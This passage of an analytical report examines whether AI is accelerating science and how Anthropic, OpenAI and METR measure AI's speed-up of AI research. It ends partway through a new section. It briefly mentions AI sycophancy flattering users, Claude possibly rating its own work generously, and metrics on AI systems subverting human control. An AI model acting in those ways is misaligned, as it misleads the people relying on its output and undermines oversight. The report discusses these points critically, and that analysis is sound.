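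Chip density grew at the same rate in this period while research effort multiplied, so a field can produce ever more research at a constant rate of progress without anyone doing poor work. According to the blog Nintil, Bloom and colleagues avoid the usual debate about stagnation by accepting that measures such as crop yields are advancing as usual and calculating how much research it takes to keep them advancing. Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline in research productivity.

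If AI made every chip researcher permanently twice as productive, the gain would offset about ten years of decline at the 6.8% annual rate. The 36.2% rise in papers that Kusumegi and colleagues estimated for arXiv authors would offset between four and five years, even if all the additional papers were real research.

Both parts of the calculation are open to dispute. The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Transistor density is about three million times higher after 43 years of doubling every two years, so if progress is measured by the density added, output per unit of research has risen more than 160,000-fold. That measure is also flawed, because the billionth transistor on a chip is worth much less than the thousandth.

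The research input is uncertain too, since chip companies also pay for work that does little for density, such as circuit design and software. If all their research spending went towards density in 1971 and only half of it does now, the increase in effort would be 9-fold instead of 18-fold. The decline would disappear only if the present share were under 6%. The decline is therefore hard to dispute for chips, even if its size is uncertain.

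The estimate for the whole economy is weaker because it relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Total factor productivity also depends on trade, regulation and the quality of management.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries is the main cause of the slowdown. They cite Adam Mastroianni, who lists times when experts declared a field finished shortly before a revolution, as with physics in the 1890s. Better tools also create new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, with their own easy questions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the shortage may explain part of the slowdown within a field. This explanation fits chip density, a single target that people have pursued for decades. It also fits the chess program and the compression contest in METR's survey, where AI produced no visible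 acceleration.

Breakthroughs may also be harder to make partly because researchers have to learn so much first. Castellacci and colleagues mention studies in which knowledge takes longer to absorb as it grows, disciplines fragment further, and teams become larger and more cautious. AI could ease the first problem by making the literature easier to search and summarise. If so, some of the decline in research productivity is reversible.

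### Faster tools and thinner papers

Scientists also decide what to do with the time AI saves them. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models this decision with optimal foraging theory, which biologists use to study how animals feed. An animal eating berries from a bush finds fewer per minute as the bush empties. It should leave when its rate of eating falls to the average it could get by moving between bushes. The closer the other bushes are, the sooner it should leave.

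In the model, a scientist starts each research project by spending a fixed time *s* on discovery, which includes forming a hypothesis and running early experiments. She then knows the project's value *v* and either drops it or develops it. Development takes time *a* for required work, such as figures and formatting, and time *b* for discretionary work, such as follow-up experiments. The payoff is *v* · *z*(*b*), where *z* is the share of the project's possible value that she achieves. As *b* increases, *z* rises from 0 towards 1 with diminishing returns.

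The scientist wants the highest average payoff per unit of time over many projects, which Duede and colleagues call λ. For each project she develops, the best choice of *b* satisfies

*v* · *z*′(*b*) = λ.

She therefore stops when another week on the paper would add only as much as an average week of her research. A tool that speeds up any part of the cycle raises λ and so makes her time more valuable.

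In the model, time is the only scarce resource, AI costs nothing and makes no mistakes, and universities and journals don't change their rules. Duede and colleagues deliberately adopted AI enthusiasts' view of the technology, so none of their results depend on AI errors.

The effect depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. If AI shortens discovery, scientists become choosier, because starting again takes less time, and they develop each project less thoroughly. If it shortens the required work, they publish weaker projects too, and develop each one less thoroughly. If it speeds up the discretionary work, they develop each project more thoroughly. The paper's phrase "more, less well" therefore describes only the first two cases.

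A simplified example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose every project has a value of 1, discovery and required work together take 4 months, and *b* months of discretionary work achieve *b*/(*b* + 1) of the value. The best choice of *b* is then √4 = 2 months. The table shows what happens when AI makes some of the work four times faster.

| Work that AI speeds up | Months per paper | Papers per year | Share of value achieved | Total value per year |
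|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 67% | 1.33 |
| Discovery and required work | 2 | 6 | 50% | 3.00 |
| Discretionary work | 5 | 2.4 | 80% | 1.92 |
| All of it | 1.5 | 8 | 67% | 5.33 |

In the second row, the number of papers triples and each paper is thinner, yet the total value more than doubles. The last row shows a general result of the model. If AI speeds up every kind of work equally, the scientist does the same work in less time, and her papers are as thorough as before. Papers get thinner only when AI helps more with starting and formatting a project than with deepening it.

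The model therefore explains why papers might multiply faster than progress, but it doesn't predict a stall. The payoff per unit of time rises in every case that Duede and colleagues consider. The extra papers would harm science only if something outside the model went wrong, for instance if a half-developed paper were worth much less than half of a finished one, or if the extra papers used up reviewers' and readers' time.

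The economist Joshua Gans says in China Science Daily's *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* (2026) that scientists can still choose to refine a project, and that polishing less may be worthwhile if it lets them produce more. Carl Bergstrom, one of the four researchers who built the model, blames a reward system that values the number of papers over their quality. He would judge tenure candidates on their five best papers, which would remove the reason to publish many weak ones.

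The model and real careers differ mainly in whether a scientist's payoff matches the value of her work to everyone else. In the model it does, because she receives a share of the project's scientific value. In a real career, a paper of little scientific value still adds a line to her CV, so she may publish more such papers than is good for science.

Gans's experience fits the model's prediction about weaker projects. According to Big Muddy Blog's *more on vibe researching* (2026), he spent about a year doing research mainly with AI and found that he finished low-quality ideas more often, because continuing took so little effort. He didn't realise that some of the results weren't significant until referees said so. In the model, a scientist knows a project's value after the discovery phase, so it may understate the problem. The blog post also mentions sycophancy, the tendency of AI models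 to flatter their users, which can make a weak result look strong.

Other evidence suggests that incentives favour quick, safe work. In a Pew survey cited in the Persuasion essay, 69% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Rzhetsky and colleagues, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, found that biomedical researchers concentrate too much, and increasingly so, on molecules already known to be important.

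The survey by Codreanu and colleagues doesn't show whether scientists use the time AI saves them for deeper projects or for extra ones. Incentives also can't explain why fields differ, since mathematicians need publications too, and discoveries have risen most clearly in mathematics.

### Crowded attention

Even if every extra paper is sound, people still have to read it. A researcher who reads 200 papers a year covers 10% of a field that publishes 2,000 papers and 1% of one that publishes 20,000. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that people who can't keep up fall back on well-known papers. Authors then avoid departing far from those papers, because readers might not notice the new work or understand how it fits into the field.

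Chu and Evans compared fields at different sizes. As the number of papers per year grew, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. New papers were less likely to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

The result about displacement relies on a disruption score, so missing references may affect it. A field's size is also hard to separate from its maturity, since settling on a successful set of ideas may make a field grow. AI might make crowding less of a problem by helping people find obscure work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted language models cited more diverse sources, including books and younger, less-cited papers.

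Evans has since applied the argument to AI research. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's keywords were distributed. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

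Lu and colleagues also tracked "ideas", which they measured as nouns in abstracts. A noun counts as active in a given year if at least ten papers used it that year and at least ten used it the next, and as dead after three years below that level. They fitted curves to the number of active ideas after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the deep learning boom, and after the Transformer. Each curve has a ceiling, or "carrying capacity", a term from ecology for the largest population a habitat can support. The ceiling rose with each breakthrough, but the number of active ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models arrived, the curve of active ideas has already begun to bend down.

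They conclude that a breakthrough can use up the variety of ideas from which researchers would build the next one, but they call their simulations and their curves for the latest period inconclusive. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that nouns are an imperfect measure of ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in old words. Computing power and investment also grew during the Transformer years, so the study can't show that the Transformer design itself narrowed researchers' attention. Much industrial research is never published, so it is missing from the data.

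The timing also fits the theory less well than it seems. The keyword measure did not change after AlexNet, so its link with breakthroughs rests on a single event. The recent downturn in active ideas may be partly an artefact of collecting the data in December 2025. A noun from 2025 could not yet have appeared in ten papers the following year, and 2024 could also look low because databases add some papers late.

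Lu and colleagues divided computer science into AI, systems and theory, and found that 53.81% of 918,862 moves between these areas ended in AI. This share is easy to misread, because up to 50% of all moves would end in AI even if equal numbers entered and left it. At most 46.19% of moves can have been out of AI, so the net gain was at least about 70,000 moves over 36 years. The study reports a net inflow every year, but the 53.81% share alone doesn't show how large the inflow was.

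In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much two randomly chosen papers differed in their words and technical terms, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015 onwards, though the trend slowed slightly after about 2021. The difference between papers stayed almost the same in physics and mathematics.

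Both groups find that computer science has narrowed and that this began before ChatGPT, though Lu and colleagues see a break in the trend in 2017 and Bekkerman and colleagues see an almost straight line. Their agreement is still some additional evidence, because Evans worked on the studies by Chu, Lu and Hao, while Bekkerman's group is separate.

A breakthrough can draw researchers together when it gives them a successful design that they all try to improve, but it can also spread them out by making neglected problems easier. A commenter from Google DeepMind on Programmable Mutter cites research in which AlphaFold made it easier for scientists to work out protein structures in less-studied areas. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold and paid for that research, but the example is plausible.

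### Checking that does not keep pace

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's effect on science to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. If the toll booth is testing and checking, more ideas and drafts make the queue longer. The growing backlog of untested hypotheses and the weak-link models both fit this explanation.

Peer review shows signs of strain. Lu and colleagues collected 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and other venues where reviewers rate their confidence in their own judgement. On a scale from 0 to 5, average confidence fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025, and it also fell at venues outside AI. Lu and colleagues suggest that many newcomers have started reviewing and that editors struggle to match papers with experts. Reviewers may also have become more modest about their expertise, and the scores alone can't rule that out.

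Even errors that anyone could catch by looking up a reference are getting through more often. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate of one per 2,828.

Other errors are much harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. Checking such work requires the data and code, which scientists often don't provide. In one study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data, 93% of the authors did not share it.

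Scientists do some checking as they work with AI. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. Scientists may also have checked some of the remaining output without telling the chatbot, for example by running the code or reading the source.

Attempts to expand checking can have side effects. Several large computer science conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about ten times as many papers as the rest. Those five do about 5% of the reviewing without the rule, and a moderate version raises their expected share to around 31%. They favour papers close to their own interests, so the accepted papers cluster around a few topics. The result depends on that preference,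 and Lu and colleagues call it an illustration, not a forecast.

The checking explanation accounts for differences between fields better than the others do. In mathematics, Lean can verify a proof, and in security, a researcher can often demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. METR found acceleration in these two fields. In biology and medicine, where a check can take months or years, acceleration is harder to find.

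Optimisation is the main exception. Anyone can verify a faster training run or a stronger chess program in hours, yet METR found no acceleration there. Easy checking therefore isn't enough when people have already made most of the easy improvements and new ideas are hard to find. AI may also help with the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find errors in papers and reproduce their results, and they think such tools could help if institutions reward their use.

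### Artefact or delay

All these explanations assume a stall, but part of it may come from the measurements. The missing references that Holst and colleagues found account for much of the reported decline in disruption. Longer reference lists also lower disruption scores, and Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of references per paper grew in all five disciplines they studied. That growth seems to have sped up recently in the health and life sciences.

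They also found that standard text had distorted a measure of breadth. Papers in those two disciplines seemed to become more alike after 2022, just when language models arrived. Much of the similarity came from statements about licences, data sharing and each author's contribution, which journals had started to include in a common format. After the team removed 105 of these phrases, most of the measured decline in breadth disappeared. Without this check, an analyst could easily have attributed the decline to AI.

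Their broader claim that most trends continued unchanged after 2022 also calls for caution. They fitted a line that could bend in 2022 to yearly data, which leaves only three years after the bend, so they could have missed moderate changes. Their data cover how scientists write and collaborate, not whether the scientists' findings are true or important. This is good evidence against a sudden transformation of scientific writing, but it can't show that discovery has continued at the same pace.

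Alternatively, AI may raise the number of breakthroughs once scientists have reorganised their work around it. Electricity is the usual precedent. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s, after owners had stopped driving every machine from one central shaft and redesigned their buildings around small motors. The economic historian Paul David drew this comparison for computers in 1990, when they too seemed to have little effect on productivity.

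Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies a similar argument to biology. He credits the speed of one unusually fast project to an animal facility, protocols approved in advance, veterinarians on standby and redesigned laboratory procedures, none of which AI provided. He expects AI to transform science eventually, but thinks institutions must change first. He also worries that university leaders will hear the promises about AI and expect more output from fewer people, which would make those changes harder.

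The delay could also come from the AI models themselves. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models scientists who use AI that is good at filling gaps between known results. They ignore AI that is too weak to help. When it is moderately capable, they choose less ambitious questions that suit it. They take on more novel questions than before only when it becomes much more capable. In this model, research would narrow first and broaden later. Most evidence on breadth comes from data ending in 2024 or 2025, so it might describe the middle stage.

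The delay explanation can be used to excuse any disappointing result. Someone who expected breakthroughs by 2026 can move the date to 2030 and then to 2040. The explanation is testable only if its supporters say which changes they expect to matter and how soon the gains should follow.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of the explanations may be true at once, but they predict different things.

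| Explanation | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Cost per discovery, including computing, keeps rising after AI's first gains | Cost per discovery falls for years on a fixed list of problems |
| Incentives | Papers become more thorough where employers judge only a few of them | Such employers see no change |
| Crowded attention | Small fields gain more than large ones that use AI equally | Large fields gain as much |
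| Slow checking | Discoveries rise first where checks are quick | Fields with slow checks speed up just as early |
| Artefact | The stall disappears in corrected records | It remains in corrected records |
| Delay | Gains are largest in laboratories that reorganised early | Reorganised laboratories do no better |

arXiv's new limit of two papers a month offers a chance to test the foraging model. Authors who used to post more now gain less from finishing a paper quickly, so they should spend longer on each one, and their papers should become more thorough than those of authors who never came near the limit. The test would work only for authors who don't ask colleagues to submit for them.

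Testing the model's prediction about selectivity requires a record of abandoned projects, which journals don't keep. Registries could provide one, because many medical researchers have to register a trial before it starts. If AI mainly speeds up writing, a larger share of registered studies should reach publication. If it mainly speeds up discovery, scientists should drop more of their projects before developing them, though many of those projects would never be registered.

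To test for crowding and slow checking, researchers would need to compare fields by both size and how quickly results can be checked. They could compare a small field with slow experiments, such as the study of a rare disease, with a large field with quick checks, such as software security. If the rare-disease researchers gain little and the security researchers gain a great deal, checking matters more than crowding. The evidence so far suggests that it does, but METR's survey covered few fields and none with slow experiments.

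Comparing laboratories that reorganise at different times could test whether poor organisation is delaying breakthroughs. A funder could pay for automated experiments and faster approvals in some laboratories, chosen at random, two years before the others, then count how many of each group's results independent teams later confirm. If the early group were no further ahead after several years, poor organisation would be a less convincing explanation for the missing breakthroughs.

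## How AI companies measure the speed-up of their own research

AI companies can track their own research more closely than outsiders can because they hold the code, the experiment logs and the test scores of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from these records. One reason for interest in such figures is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence on this subject still depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

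Published speed-up figures range from less than 2x to 52x because some measure activity, such as lines of code, while others measure task speed, the AI's autonomy, or the progress of the company's models.

### Code and agent hours

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic counts only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable figure of 50% of new code at Google.

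The share of code that Claude writes is hard to translate into speed. If people write 20 lines a day and Claude's output rises from 80 lines to 180, total output doubles but Claude's share rises only from 80% to 90%. The share could also rise with no gain if people stopped writing the code that Claude now writes.

Code per engineer is closer to a measure of speed. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap on GitHub, where releases rose far less than lines of code.

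Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the eightfold rise implies for researchers' uplift. If non-coding work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit. A reader of his post gives the example of engineers who spent half their time coding. If every feature still needs the same mix of work, even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many features, and so merge at most twice as much code. On the same assumptions, an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. Few engineers code that much, so AI is probably speeding up the other work too, or the extra code is worth less than the old code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

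OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. These figures measure input, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

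The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing capacity grew significantly over the same period, which could have raised the number of experiments even without agents.

### Speed on a task and staff estimates

Anthropic's 52-fold figure comes from a test it repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

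The 52 measures how much faster the finished program runs than the starting one, not how quickly Claude did the work. It therefore depends on how slow the starting program was. If Anthropic had started from a version a person had already made 4 times faster, the same final program would have scored 13. Anthropic warns against reading the number as a real-world training speed-up. It considers the rise from 3 to 52 more informative, because every model faced the same task.

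Companies also ask staff to estimate how much AI increases their output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of two times for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February. By the autumn, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model gave an average estimate of around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

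These answers require the same guess about working without AI that misled the programmers in METR's first trial. Anthropic itself expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier survey evidence, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample, finer-grained answers and different framing. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the gain in labour productivity from Mythos Preview at around 1.6 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that estimates can be inflated because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

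The rise from 2 to 12 would still show a sixfold change if the bias stayed constant. But the bias may also have changed, because the early figures came from surveys and the latest from informal Slack polls and interviews.

### How much the AI does alone

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

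Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, it sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks.

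Claude is therefore rating work that Claude did, and a rater that is generous towards its own kind of work would inflate the share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of standard methods. The steps in the scale can also exaggerate change. If a quarter of all tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a slightly better model could have moved them all up to AL4 at once.

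Automation may also create new work for people, which a fixed list of old tasks would miss. Anthropic compared its July tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people, which makes this less of a concern. But the share of tasks led by agents still doesn't measure speed, since an agent can lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude is getting better at choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

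Anthropic picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage.

On autonomy, OpenAI claims that it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Over the last six months measured, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows human direction,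 but it means that people often have to correct the system.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's success rates aren't comparable. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May, counting a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. OpenAI can count a task as a success even if someone stepped in. It also leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could raise or lower its rate.

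Agents do much less of the work of choosing what to study. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

### The twofold test

Anthropic tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace at which its models improve. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic again judged that the test had not been met. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic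 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The fullest outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models and had the right to redact confidential information.

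METR estimated the speed-up from Anthropic's scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

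Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a small news site, reports that other analysis choices gave speed-up figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its measured acceleration an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own trend would be the better guide to its progress.

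METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which makes the AI-attributable pace about 1.7 times the old one. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace gives 1.2 to 2.6 by the same calculation. On this evidence, Anthropic could be on either side of its threshold, though Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it.

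Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check the slope more easily than the 80%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish's explanation that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

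### Estimating the pace without AI

The twofold test compares Anthropic with an imaginary Anthropic that has the same staff and computers but no AI help, while METR's figure of 1.9 compares the company with its own past. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 1.9. If the pace without AI would have fallen to 0.8 because ideas are getting harder to find, AI has multiplied the pace by about 2.4. If extra staff and computing would have raised it to 1.2 without AI, AI has multiplied it by about 1.6.

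One way to estimate the missing baseline is to take the observed trend and remove the effects of other causes. Before METR's assessment, Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump with Mythos Preview, since the model cost about five times as much to use. METR, which has access to internal data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. It also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

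Another way is to start from researchers' uplift and calculate what it does to progress. This needs an assumption about how labour combines with computing, because a researcher who writes experiments faster still needs processors to run them. Todd takes Greenblatt's 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity to mean a progress multiplier of about 1.2. If the relationship is a power law, the progress multiplier is

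*M* = *L*^0.39,

where *L* is the gain in labour productivity and the exponent is ln 1.2 / ln 1.6. A weak-link formula can pass through the same point, and it has the same shape as Amdahl's law:

*M* = 1 / (0.56 + 0.44/*L*).

| Gain in labour productivity | Progress, power law | Progress, weak link |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.8 |

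Both formulas fit Todd's pair of numbers, but a sixfold labour gain passes the twofold test under the power law, while no gain is large enough under the other formula. Both are consistent with Anthropic's estimate, reported by Todd, that even a fourfold labour gain would less than double overall progress. Under the power law, METR's figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI corresponds to a labour gain of about fourfold, a third of what staff reported in the autumn.

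How much AI can speed up the companies' research depends largely on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic has described human code review as a new bottleneck, and OpenAI expects computing power to limit progress more as other constraints ease.

A company could also randomly assign some teams to use AI and others to work without it. Chan and colleagues include such trials among their proposed metrics but warn that they take much more effort than surveys. METR's second programming trial showed that people avoid tasks they may have to do without AI. The groups would also be hard to keep separate, because the teams without AI would still use tools that AI had helped to write, which would hide part of its effect. The teams with AI might take a larger share of the company's computing,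 which would exaggerate the effect.

Forced interruptions are an easier way to compare research with and without AI. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments, and computing for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell 59.2% in the following week. But computing for other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers had used the processors for other work, so the week shows little about how fast they would have progressed without AI.

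### How 52 times can mean less than twice

Suppose, generously, that AI makes a researcher 52 times as fast at tasks that take up 24 hours of a 40-hour week. Those tasks now take less than half an hour, but the other 16 hours of work remain, so the week's work takes about 16.5 hours and labour productivity is 2.4 times as high. Under the power law above, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers still share the same processors.

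The effect of the training-code result is smaller still, because 52 isn't how much faster Claude worked. The test program also had plenty of room for improvement, while specialists have usually already tuned the code for a company's largest training runs. The result is evidence that Claude has become very good at one kind of optimisation, which takes up a small part of the 24 hours.

### Checks from outside

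Most of the companies' tests use tasks with clear scores, and in one of them agents far outscored two human researchers. Anthropic gave Claude-based agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the supervised model recovered. The human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

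Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show why a company that counts completed experiments could overestimate its progress, since agents can complete an experiment without producing a result that experts accept.

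Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Some come from ordinary business records, such as the number of researchers, the distribution of computing, and capital's share of research spending. If AI is replacing labour, spending should move from salaries to computing. Other metrics include how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how many incidents involve AI systems subverting human control. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

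Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. One relevant input is the share of computing for AI research and development that goes to safety work, which was about 6% in a sample week in July, according to Anthropic's September post. Because some of these figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals.

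### The published measures compared

The table lists the measures by what they record. Only those in the last two rows estimate the speed of research as a whole, and both depend on Anthropic's internal data.

| Measure | Latest figure | What is counted | Who rates it | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code, Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Merged lines | Automatic tracing | Activity |
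| AI-written code, Google | 50%, 2026 | New code | Google | Activity |
| Code per engineer, Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Merged lines per day | Automatic count | Activity |
| Agent use, OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, August 2026 | Agents' running time | Automatic count | Activity |
| Training-code test, Anthropic | About 52 times, April 2026 | Speed of one program | Timer and correctness checks | Task speed |
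| Staff estimates, Anthropic | About 12 times, autumn 2026 | Perceived output with and without AI | Staff | Perceived uplift |
| R&D Automation Index, Anthropic | 26% led by Claude, August 2026 | Tasks in internal records | Claude | Autonomy |
| Human help, OpenAI | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks, to July 2026 | Tasks with at least one intervention | AI classifier | Autonomy |
| Twofold test, Anthropic | At least 1.5 times, not met, September 2026 | Pace against an estimated pace without AI | Anthropic | Progress |
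| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 1.9 times, October 2026 | Benchmark scores before and after October 2025 | METR | Progress |

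## Which measure a forecast of AI accelerating AI needs

A forecast of AI accelerating its own development depends on the progress multiplier, which here means the factor by which AI help speeds up improvement in AI models. Most figures published by AI companies measure something else, such as code, task speed or how productive researchers feel. A forecaster also needs to know how the multiplier changes as models improve, because that determines whether the acceleration fades or reinforces itself.

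### The feedback equation

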